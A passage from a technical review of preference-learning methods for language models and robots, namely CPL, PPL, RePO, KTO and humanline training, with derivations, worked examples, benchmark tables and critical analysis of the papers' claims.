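The main tests used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on. Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL, which learns a reward function from the preferences and then trains value functions and a policy. When learning from camera images, CPL needed 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL, and trained 1.6 times as fast. CPL did best when the dataset contained many comparisons for each segment.

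An algorithm supplied the preferences in those tests. A smaller test used human preferences, with 100 or 500 per dataset. CPL scored 109.1 on one version of a hopping task, where P-IQL scored 88.6, but on a walking task CPL scored 48.3 and P-IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences for the walking task did not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. That is possible, but if any failure can be explained by judges who don't follow the model, the successes are weak evidence that other judges do.

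### When a weaker policy produced the behaviour

Optimal advantage measures an action as if perfect behaviour followed it. PPL's measure instead depends on what the behaviour policy, $\mu$, would have done next. In the earlier arithmetic example, the model's later mistakes account for 0.5 of the 0.7 regret for guessing.

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* argues that ignoring which policy produced a behaviour causes an error called likelihood mismatch. For example, a weak policy might do better by going to state B, where it earns 10, while the best policy does better by going to state A, where it earns 20. The weak policy's record makes B look better, and the best policy's makes A look better. If an algorithm attributes both records to the best policy, chance is the only explanation left for why the same behaviour in the same place led to different results. The algorithm therefore learns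 that the world is less predictable than it is, and may end up preferring B. Labelling each record with the policy that produced it removes the contradiction.

To put this into a loss, the researchers need to write regret using only probabilities. The key step is their policy deviation theorem, which follows from what happens at a single state. Averaged over the choices of $\mu$, and including the bonus for variety, the value of acting once and then switching to the best policy is

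$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[Q^*(s,a) - \alpha\log\mu(a|s)\big] = V^*(s) - \alpha\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)$$

because $Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s) + \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. Letting $\mu$ choose instead of $\pi^*$ therefore costs exactly $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between them. If the best policy takes a good turn 80% of the time and $\mu$ takes it 50% of the time, the cost is 0.22 when $\alpha = 1$. Adding up these costs over all the later states that $\mu$ would visit gives the theorem:

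$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\mu(s,a) = \alpha\,\bar{\mathbb{D}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*; s,a), \qquad \bar{\mathbb{D}} = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\sum_{l>0}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu(\cdot|s_l)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|s_l)\big)\right]$$

Regret is $V^*(s) - Q^\mu(s,a)$, so subtracting it from zero gives the score for one action:

$$-\text{regret} = \alpha\big(\log\pi^*(a|s) - \bar{\mathbb{D}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s,a)\big)$$

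The first part is CPL's score. When the loss subtracts one segment's score from the other's, the difference between the second parts is what the paper calls contrastive KL regularisation. This term pulls the trained policy towards the one that produced the preferred segment and pushes it away from the one that produced the rejected segment.

Computing $\bar{\mathbb{D}}$ exactly would require running each behaviour policy again from every step. The researchers instead use the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample of what the policy would have done, look a fixed number of steps ahead, and take the average. Looking ahead zero steps reduces the method to CPL. If the behaviour policy is unknown, they assume it took each recorded action with certainty.

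The paper also points out that many reward functions can share one optimal policy, and that regret is the same for all of them. This is an improvement over partial return, because a developer doesn't have to choose among those reward functions. But optimal advantage has the same property, so this is not a reason to prefer PPL to CPL.

### PPL's results on robot tasks

The researchers built four new datasets for the same six MetaWorld tasks. Two came from policies that succeeded about 50% of the time, and two also drew on policies that succeeded about 20% of the time. The "dense" datasets compare every segment with every other, while the "sparse" ones use each segment in a single comparison. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. Supervised fine-tuning here means imitating the preferred segments and ignoring the rejected ones.

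| Dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success rate, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One success rate, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL has the best average on every dataset, with only about 6.3% of P-IQL's parameters, but results vary widely between tasks. On the mixed, sparse data, PPL succeeded at picking from a bin 84% of the time and P-IQL 48%, while P-IQL was better at opening a door, by 44% to 34%. P-IQL won in 10 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. It opened the door more often on all four datasets, and usually did better at sliding a plate and sweeping an object into a hole. On the door task, PPL collected the most reward despite its low success rate, so the benchmark's hand-written reward function may partly explain that rate.

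Hejna and colleagues labelled each pair of these segments without human judges. They trained an oracle agent that always succeeded and based the labels on regret, as estimated by the agent's critic, the network that predicts future rewards. These labels favour methods that assume people judge by regret. The lead over P-IQL may be smaller than it appears, because P-IQL can also learn well from such labels. The researchers expected the labels to help P-IQL, since optimal advantages make an informative reward.

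The labels are a more serious problem for PPL's comparison with CPL. A critic of this kind estimates what would happen if the oracle took over after each action. The labels therefore seem to follow optimal advantage, whichever policy produced the segment, and CPL assumes that the judge does the same. PPL assumes something else and still beat CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations, so its lead cannot come from a more accurate description of the judge.

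PPL also barely beat CPL on Hejna and colleagues' original datasets, which cover the same tasks and also came from policies that succeeded about 50% of the time. PPL averaged 65% to CPL's 64% on the dense version, and 63% to 62% on the sparse version. If likelihood mismatch explained CPL's poor results on the new data, it should have hurt CPL on the old data too.

Other differences between the datasets offer a better explanation. Hejna and colleagues removed the robot's steps after it succeeded, while the PPL researchers kept them. The new labels may also be noisier, because the PPL researchers skipped a step that would have made the critic more accurate. They applied dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, only when reproducing CPL's results on the original data.

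One experiment supports the use of policy labels. When the researchers dropped the true behaviour policies and assumed that actions were chosen with certainty, performance fell slightly on data from policies with one success rate and substantially on mixed data, as expected from likelihood mismatch. This shows that the labels help the algorithm learn, but not that a human judge would take account of who was acting.

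### From robots to text

RePO keeps PPL's argument but replaces the bonus for variety with the KL penalty that developers already use for language models. The state $s_t$ is now the prompt plus the text so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Kim and colleagues show that the formula for regret changes in one place, where a ratio to the reference policy replaces the plain probability:

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_t) - Q^\mu(s_t,a_t) = -\alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} - \bar{\mathbb{D}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*;s_t,a_t)\right)$$

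The log ratio is the same one that appears in DPO. The divergence $\bar{\mathbb{D}}$ is new, and it measures how far the model that wrote the answer would stray from the best policy in the rest of the text. To estimate it, Kim and colleagues put the policy in training in place of the best policy and use the tokens that the author actually wrote. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the estimated score at step $t$ is

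$$-\widehat{\text{regret}} = \alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}{\mu(a_{t+l}|s_{t+l})}\right)$$

Suppose we compare one step from a preferred answer with one from a rejected answer, with $\alpha = 1$. Their log ratios to the reference policy are 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. Their average future terms are −0.2 and −0.9, so the policy being trained gives the later tokens about 82% and 41% of the probability that their authors gave them.

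| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Log ratio plus future term | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

Most of the predicted preference now comes from the text after the step. The preferred answer's estimated regret is −0.1. Regret can be negative, even though it measures a shortfall from the best, because $V^*$ subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A very good token can therefore have a higher value than the state in which it was chosen.

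The estimator averages the future costs instead of summing them as the theorem does. If each of the next 100 tokens had a cost of 0.2, the undiscounted sum would be 20, but the estimator would give 0.2. Averaging is a sensible way to keep long answers from swamping the log ratio, but the result is no longer the regret described in the theory.

Kim and colleagues recorded each author's token probabilities when they generated their data. Most public datasets don't include these probabilities, and models from different families often split text into tokens differently, which makes the probabilities hard to compute afterwards. For these cases they offer RePO_det, which assumes the author gave every token a probability of 1. Since $\log 1 = 0$, the author's probability $\mu$ drops out of the formula, and the future term becomes the average log-probability of the remaining text under the policy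 being trained.

Kim and colleagues also present a lemma to explain why regret should favour finished solutions over unfinished ones. According to the lemma, the last token of a correct solution has no more regret than an earlier step has on average, if the behaviour policy is closer to the best policy than to the reference. The proof contains a sign error, and the lemma is false as stated. Suppose the behaviour policy is the best policy and chooses a good method 90% of the time, while the reference chooses it 50% of the time, and both then write the final answer with certainty. The final answer has a regret of 0, which is higher than the earlier choice's average of −0.37 when $\alpha = 1$. The proof works if the behaviour policy is closer to the reference instead, but that is hardly the case the lemma is meant to cover.

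### How RePO did on chat

For the chat experiments, Kim and colleagues took 16,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answered every prompt. GPT-5-mini then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average score became the preferred one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one.

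Kim and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B on these pairs. They evaluated the results with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline answer, and with MT-Bench, for which GPT-4.1 scored answers out of 10. The AlpacaEval figures below are corrected for length. KTO is based on prospect theory, RPO is DPO with an added reward for likely text, and TDPO is a token-by-token version of DPO.

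| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B | MT-Bench, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9% | 23.4% | 44.5% | 6.79 |
| TDPO | 12.2% | 14.5% | 30.9% | 6.24 |
| RPO | 18.6% | 17.7% | 41.9% | 7.05 |
| KTO | 34.7% | 30.4% | 63.9% | 8.22 |
| RePO_det | 35.0% | 26.6% | 59.9% | 8.18 |
| RePO | 36.6% | 27.1% | 60.1% | 8.09 |

RePO clearly beat DPO in every comparison. It did not consistently beat KTO, although Kim and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed existing baselines. KTO beat RePO on Arena-Hard at both model sizes and on MT-Bench at both sizes with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, RePO won at 1.7B, by 5.43 to 5.32, and KTO won at 4B, by 6.93 to 6.78.

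RePO's best results against KTO were on AlpacaEval. Without the correction for length, RePO won 43.7% of its comparisons at 1.7B parameters and KTO won 38.9%, while at 4B RePO led by more than four points. The correction cut RePO's lead at 1.7B to 1.9 points, so longer answers probably account for part of the uncorrected lead. Kim and colleagues give no error bars for the chat results, and a lead of 1.9 points could easily be noise.

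These results are weak evidence about human judgement, because a model produced the labels and other models judged the results. The labelling procedure also matched the theory poorly. GPT-5-mini was instructed to evaluate each text separately, so it had no reason to compare an answer with a better alternative. It could also read every answer to the end, so it had no continuation to predict. The label recorded which answer had the higher score, much as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

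### What regret adds when both answers are complete

Fidelity to the judge does not explain RePO's advantage over DPO on this data. If a whole answer counts as one action, nothing follows it, so $\bar{\mathbb{D}}$ is zero and RePO's loss is the same as DPO's. The two methods differ only because RePO divides the answer into tokens and takes into account, at each one, how the answer's author would have continued, but a judge who has read the whole answer already knows how it continued.

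Likelihood mismatch cannot explain this either. It arises when an algorithm cannot distinguish a policy's mistakes from bad luck, and adding a token to a text involves no luck. Kim and colleagues accept this in an appendix, writing that PPL's justification becomes less direct for language models. They instead base the case for RePO on the psychology of imagined futures and alternatives, which has little bearing on a model that scores finished answers.

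A simpler reading of the formula is that the extra term further rewards making the preferred text likely and the rejected text unlikely. The author's probabilities are fixed numbers, so training can change the future term only by changing $\log\pi_\theta$, the log-probability that the policy gives to the recorded text. The author's probabilities affect only how much each pair counts. In the example above, the weight on the pair falls from 0.45 to 0.29 because the prediction is already closer to the label.

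The extra term also gives later tokens more weight. Kim and colleagues' published loss adds up the estimate over every step, so a late token appears in the future term of every token before it. In an answer of 100 tokens, the last has about six times the weight of the first, whereas DPO weights them equally. This could help when the end of an answer decides whether it is right, but the particular weights come from averaging over the remaining steps, not from the theory of human judgement.

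RePO_det tests this account because it uses no information about the author. If knowing the behaviour policy were essential, RePO_det should lose most of RePO's gain over DPO. At 1.7B, it kept about 87% of the gain on AlpacaEval and 86% on Arena-Hard, and at 4B it kept 99% on Arena-Hard. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that recorded text is enough to approximate the divergence, but it is at least as good a sign that the useful ingredient is the likelihood of the text.

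Other methods add likelihood to preference training without any theory of regret, though not in the same way:

- RPO adds a separate reward for giving high probability to answers from a baseline policy. The reward continues to act after the model has learned to rank a pair correctly.
- SimPO, a method from 2024, drops the reference policy and compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, with a fixed margin between them.
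- RePO_det keeps DPO's log ratio and adds a comparison of average log-probabilities inside the same logistic function.

RePO_det is closer to SimPO than to RPO. Suppose two answers have the same length, and training lowers the log-probability of every token in both by 0.5. RPO's extra term penalises this change if the baseline policy's answers also become less likely. SimPO and RePO_det don't penalise it, because the two reductions cancel. The extra term in RePO_det therefore gives the model a second way to tell the answers apart, rather than keeping the preferred answer likely in absolute terms as a regulariser usually would.

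RPO did worse than DPO on three of the four measures in the table, so rewarding likely text is not enough. The contrast between the answers may be what helps. TDPO includes this contrast, but it measures the distance from the reference policy and adds no reward for the tokens in the preferred answer. It came last on all four measures. That fits the likelihood account, although Kim and colleagues also used different coefficients, setting $\alpha$ to 1 for RePO and the corresponding coefficient to 0.1 for DPO and TDPO.

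The comparison omits SimPO, which would have been the most informative baseline. Another useful test would be to give DPO the same token weights and coefficient as RePO. If DPO then matched RePO, regret would still have been a valuable way to discover a good loss, but the loss's success would not come from a better model of people. Researchers could also randomly swap the recorded probabilities between authors to see whether RePO loses its small gain over RePO_det.

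### Plans for agents and large-scale training

The case for regret should be stronger for AI agents that search the web, run code or deal with customers. People may have to judge their work before it is finished, and chance again affects the outcome because a website can be down or a customer can change her mind. Likelihood mismatch is then possible, as it was for robots. Hejna and colleagues suggested in 2023 that CPL could train models on several turns of dialogue, but they knew of no dataset of preferences about such dialogues.

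In his Manifund application, Cho proposes to fill part of this gap by extending PPL and RePO to agents, training them on a mixture of human and automatic feedback, and testing them on tool-use benchmarks. The minimum budget of $35,000 includes $7,000 for collecting and storing human judgements, which RePO's chat experiments lacked. He warns that mixed feedback is harder to analyse and could give worse results than either kind alone.

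The second part of the plan concerns asynchronous training, in which some machines generate text while others update the model. The text often comes from an older copy of the model, so the behaviour policy differs from the policy being trained. RePO's formula can naturally account for this difference, and a developer can record the older copy's probabilities as it generates text. Cho intends to work out how far common corrections for stale text move the learned reward away from the true one. He concedes that a developer with ample computing power could collect more data instead, and that steadier training does not always produce a better model.

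## Training with prospect theory's model of human value and probability

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) uses prospect theory instead of regret, and did about as well as RePO in Kim and colleagues' chat tests. It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the theory. Prospect theory has a value function for how good or bad an outcome feels and a weighting function for how much its probability counts. KTO uses only the value function. A later method called humanline adds probability weighting.

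### How people value a gamble

The value function compares each outcome $z$ with a reference point $z_0$, such as the money a person already has. If $g = z - z_0$ is the gain, or the loss when it is negative, its value is

$$v(g) = \begin{cases} g^{\alpha} & \text{for gains } (g \ge 0)\\ -\lambda\,|g|^{\alpha} & \text{for losses } (g < 0)\end{cases}$$

Tversky and Kahneman fitted this formula to the prices people put on gambles and found median values of $\alpha = 0.88$ and $\lambda = 2.25$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, each extra dollar matters less than the one before, which psychologists call diminishing sensitivity. Winning $50 has a value of 31.3, and winning $100 has a value of 57.5, which is less than twice as much. The factor $\lambda$ represents loss aversion. Losing $100 has a value of −129.5, so the loss matters more than twice as much as an equal gain.

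Suppose a gamble gives a 20% chance of winning $100, a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of losing $100. It pays $30 on average. Multiplying the subjective value of each outcome by its true probability and adding the results gives 4.4. This is slightly above zero, so someone with this value function would barely accept the gamble.

According to prospect theory, people also give extreme outcomes too much weight and moderate ones too little. A curve distorts the probability $a$ of doing at least this well:

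$$\Omega(a) = \frac{a^{\gamma}}{\big(a^{\gamma} + (1-a)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ leaves probabilities as they are, but for most people $\gamma$ is lower. With $\gamma = 0.61$, the curve raises the chance of winning at least $100 from 0.20 to 0.26, and lowers the chance of winning at least $50 from 0.80 to 0.61. The weight on winning exactly $50 is therefore $0.61 - 0.26 = 0.35$. For losses, the cumulative probabilities start from the worst outcome rather than the best.

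| Outcome | Probability | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 57.5 |
| Win $50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 31.3 |
| Lose $100 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −129.5 |

With these weights the gamble's total value is −7.9, so the same person now turns it down. (The table uses the same $\gamma$ for gains and losses, although the theory allows them to differ.)

### Learning from single answers

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to train on single answers marked good or bad, such as those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. These labels are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons. In place of dollars, they use the log ratio from DPO, which measures how much more probable training has made an answer:

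$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z_0))\big] & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))\big] & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ replaces the power function because the power function made training numerically unstable. It keeps the S shape, so its slope is greatest at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. If $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 1$ and both weights are 1, a good answer with $r = 2$ has a loss of 0.475, and a bad answer with $r = -1$ has a loss of 0.45.

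An annotator never sees $r$, whereas a gambler receives the dollars that the value function describes. The derivation of DPO justifies using $r$ as the reward, because once training has reached the best policy, an answer's log ratio equals its reward, up to a scale factor and a constant for each prompt. Before then, $r$ describes the state of the network, and an excellent answer can have a low $r$.

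Ethayarajh and colleagues set the reference point, $z_0$, by assuming that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. Under this assumption, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Sampling enough answers to measure it would be slow, so they pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to the next prompt and average the log ratios. If four such mismatched pairs have log ratios of 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.4. They set negative averages to zero. They avoid the matching answers because people often chose those for being especially good or bad. They also point out that a person's own baseline would be biased towards answers they had seen recently, but this is an analogy, since nobody measured annotators' baselines.

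The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ replace the loss-aversion factor and are both 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When the numbers of good and bad answers differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that the good answers count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as the bad ones. With ten bad answers for every good one and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. The recommended settings therefore tend to give more weight to gains, whereas people give more weight to losses. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, the researchers suggest giving more weight to the bad answers.

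### Which parts of the theory help

Ethayarajh and colleagues changed one part of KTO at a time while training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO, standard | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
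| KTO with DPO's curve instead of the S shape | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO with a straight line instead of the S shape | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| KTO with bad answers counting double | 47.0% | 30.5% |

The S shape accounts for most of KTO's lead over DPO here, and the reference point helps a little. Loss aversion makes both scores worse. The tested setting closest to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 counts bad answers double, so a loss function closer to the human one did worse on these tasks.

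The S shape may help because it limits the influence of wrong labels, a reason unrelated to gambling. Suppose an annotator marked an answer good by mistake, and its log ratio is 60 below the reference point, or 0.2 per token in a 300-token answer. KTO's curve is nearly flat there, so the answer has about 1% of the influence on training that it would have at the reference point. DPO gives almost its maximum weight to a pair with the same gap in the wrong direction. KTO therefore gives little weight to many of the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Ethayarajh and colleagues offer this explanation, and warn that KTO could also ignore correctly labelled answers that are hard to learn. Tolerance of bad labels would help with mistakes made by people or programs, including any in UltraFeedback, whose labels are synthetic.

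KTO also handles disagreement among annotators differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference policy gives B 100 times the probability of A. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy multiplies A's relative odds by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so B remains more likely. KTO with equal weights and a fixed reference point keeps raising A's relative odds for as long as training lasts. Ethayarajh and colleagues count this as an advantage when labels are noisy. But when the labels come from two groups with settled views, the model learns to give only the majority's preferred answer, which they acknowledge is unfair under many theories of fairness.

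The paper also defines a wider family of "human-aware losses", which includes DPO and PPO. A loss in this family must have a reference point and a value function that never decreases, but it doesn't need loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity. In tests on seven models, two methods from the family did at least as well as two from outside it, though the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Because the tests compared only four methods and the definition is so loose, the results are weak evidence that resembling human judgement helps.

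### KTO's record since 2024

The original experiments used older models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. Without supervised fine-tuning first, KTO beat DPO on three Llama models, two of them significantly, and did not differ significantly from DPO on the Pythia models. KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama 7B after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers. On another dataset, KTO won 63.1% of its comparisons when trained on only one answer per prompt, while DPO won 60.0% when trained on full pairs. The margins of error were almost four points, so this result shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO.

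*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) lists KTO apart from the methods that are algebraically equivalent to DPO, so any gain over DPO would come from a different loss. But KTO's lead over DPO has not held up consistently. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes with the same data and code. KTO and DPO scored about the same on GSM8K up to 3 billion parameters, but at 7 billion KTO scored 80.2% to DPO's 83.9%. Li also ran DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters, and none of the alternatives beat DPO significantly.

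Li used the same learning rate for every method, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage, since Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it works best at 2 to 10 times the rate for DPO. The preference pairs also came from the models' own attempts at mathematics problems, so the study doesn't measure how well either loss fits human labels.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, used human preferences, for example between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested five objectives, including KTO and DPO, on a new domain such as news. How they adapted the model to the new domain often mattered more than the objective. Llama 3.1 8B wrote its best news summaries after training to imitate a larger model's summaries, with no preference loss. But training on such synthetic data made the models' outputs less varied.

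*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a competing loss beat KTO on Anthropic's HH data, though the loss's developers ran that test. KTO is still used where responses are labeled individually. *MR-Align* (2025), for instance, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual, and cites its tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad examples. This practical advantage doesn't depend on prospect theory being true.

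### Fresh answers and clipped updates

DPO and KTO usually train offline, on a fixed set of answers that often come from other models. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers and learns from the scores that a reward model or an automatic check gives them. Online training tends to give better results, but it is slower and less stable.

PPO and a simpler algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are the usual online methods. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and gives each an advantage $A$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Leaving out the KL penalty, each token then contributes

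$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the previous one. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and training has raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, so $\rho = 1.3$. If $A = 1$, the contribution is capped at 1.2, so the token no longer affects the update if its probability rises further. If $A = -1$, the contribution is −1.3, and training can still lower the probability. PPO introduced clipping to keep training stable. It clips in the same way but gets its advantages from a learned value function.

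Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, argue that both online sampling and clipping work partly because they match how people perceive probability.

### From perceived probability to clipping

Their argument starts from the aim of making a model's outputs as valuable as possible to people. Prospect theory weights each outcome by its perceived probability, so a developer should train on answers in proportion to those perceived probabilities, $\omega$. If the developer samples from some other distribution $Q$, and the value function never exceeds $V$ in size, the estimate of human value is off by at most

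$$V\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

With $V = 1$ and a divergence of 0.02, the error is at most 0.2. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy's own answers come closer to $\omega$ than answers from a weaker or stronger model, because $\omega$ is a distorted version of the policy's probabilities. They illustrate this with curves based on the theory and did not measure anyone's perceptions.

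The argument for online sampling would hold even if people perceived probabilities perfectly. In that case, $\gamma$ would be 1, $\omega$ would equal the policy's distribution, and sampling from the policy would be exactly right. The success of online training is therefore not evidence that people distort the probabilities of text.

The distortion matters in the next step, where Liu and colleagues try to make answers from any source resemble a sample from $\omega$. They use rejection sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and discards some at random so that the rest follow another. Their rule discards a token when

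$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{token})} < M B, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1)$$

where $M$ is an upper limit on the ratio, and $B$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The derivation has three steps:

1. Any particular long answer is very improbable, so the weighting curve reduces to about $p^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.61$, a one-in-a-million answer gets a weight of about 1 in 4,600.
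2. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the rule can treat each token separately.
3. Ordinary rejection sampling compares a ratio with $M$ times a uniform random number. Raising the probabilities to the power $\gamma$ turns the uniform number into one from the Beta distribution.

The first step assumes that almost no probability lies on outcomes more extreme than the one being weighted, an assumption that cannot hold for ordinary answers. In the earlier gamble, ignoring the $100 prize would raise the weight on winning $50 from 0.35 to 0.47.

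The third step contains an error. The candidates are sampled from the reference policy with their true probabilities, but the rule divides by those probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$. Suppose the reference policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the current policy gives each 0.5. Their perceived probabilities should also be equal, but with $\gamma = 0.61$ the first token makes up 63% of the tokens the rule keeps. The rule would be correct only if the candidates had been sampled with distorted probabilities too.

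Liu and colleagues then prove that the clipped term in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a more general rule, which they call humanline sampling. This rule adds a second test for ratios that are too high, lets both parameters of each Beta distribution vary, and stops a rejected token from influencing the update instead of removing it from the text. In the proof, they let both parameters grow without limit while keeping the average of $B$ fixed. If $M = 4$ and the average is 0.2, the random threshold $MB$ converges to 0.8. The threshold in the second test similarly converges to 1.2. Only tokens with ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 then influence the update, which is what the clipped term does when $\epsilon = 0.2$.

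The limit is mathematically valid, but it removes the part of the rule that was supposed to describe people. In the rule derived from prospect theory, the first Beta parameter is $\gamma$, which is at most 1, and the second is exactly 1. At the limit, both parameters are infinite and $\gamma$ disappears. The same construction can produce almost any clipping range. The theorem therefore shows that humanline sampling is flexible enough to include clipping, but gives no reason to think that clipping resembles human perception.

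### The humanline changes

The humanline version of DPO, KTO or GRPO makes two changes to the training loop:

- **Syncing.** Every $k$ steps, after calculating the loss but before updating the policy, the program copies the policy's weights into the reference policy. With $k = 1$, the reference is always one step behind.
- **Clipping.** Before the loss uses any token's probability ratio, the program clips it to a fixed range, which was 0.22 to 4.48 in the main experiments. A token that has gone from 1% to 10% has a ratio of 10, so it has no influence on that update.

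Liu and colleagues chose clipping over the random rule because it was faster, more stable and at least as effective. They explain syncing as moving the reference point as the model improves, because people judge a better model by a higher standard. Syncing also affects how pairs are weighted. In ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference in the right direction. If the reference follows one step behind, the gap usually stays small, so the weight stays nearly constant and nothing holds the policy near its starting point.

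### How humanline training performed

The main experiments trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to follow instructions. A reward model chose the better and worse answers in both the offline and online data, and GPT-4.1 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives win rates corrected for length, with uncorrected rates in brackets.

| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
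| KTO | 17.4% (14.1%) | 22.2% (14.7%) | 22.5% (19.5%) |
| DPO | 18.1% (16.1%) | 24.8% (20.2%) | 25.0% (23.0%) |
| GRPO | 15.5% (12.6%) | 25.2% (18.1%) | 25.1% (18.8%) |

AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, so its scores can be corrected for length. On the corrected scores, which are probably fairer, online training did 1.3 to 1.6 times as well as offline training, and humanline closed almost the whole gap. On the uncorrected scores, humanline closed most of the gap for GRPO, a little over half for DPO and only about a tenth for KTO. The results for Gemma 2 27B with DPO also depended on the correction. Offline humanline training scored about the same as online training with it (67.5% and 66.5%), but lower without it (61.4% and 74.2%).

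The online version of GRPO was also weaker than it could have been. To keep the amount of data equal, Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt but trained on only the best and worst. Every advantage was therefore 1 or −1, which they acknowledge wastes GRPO's ability to use finer differences in reward.

Humanline needs suitable offline data. When the 27B model learned from answers by Llama 3 8B instead of Gemma 2 9B, humanline reached only 56.3%, about ten points below online training. Liu and colleagues found that the answers' probability under the starting model was a good predictor of success. The least probable quarter, with typical token probabilities between about 36% and 70%, gave significantly worse results than the rest. So offline data work best when they resemble what the model might have written, which fits the usual explanations of why online data help.

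Offline humanline GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO, while online GRPO took over 12 times as long, hence the claim that humanline is more than six times faster than online GRPO. The saving may be smaller in practice, because large developers often generate text and train at the same time, and the online runs did not.

Most of the improvement came from syncing. Clipping alone did no better than offline training, and syncing alone still did not match online training. Varying the clipping range barely changed the results. Liu and colleagues also tried an older syncing method that copies the policy after the update, and it did much worse. But that version synced every 1,024 steps, so we can't tell whether the timing or the frequency made the difference.

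### Do people distort the probabilities of text?

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues left probability weighting out of KTO because people do not see a language model's full distribution of outputs. They also wrote that a value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text. In Humanline, Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on KTO, assume that the distortion for text has the same shape as for money. They list this assumption as a limitation and consider it intractable to measure people's perceptions over so many possible outputs.

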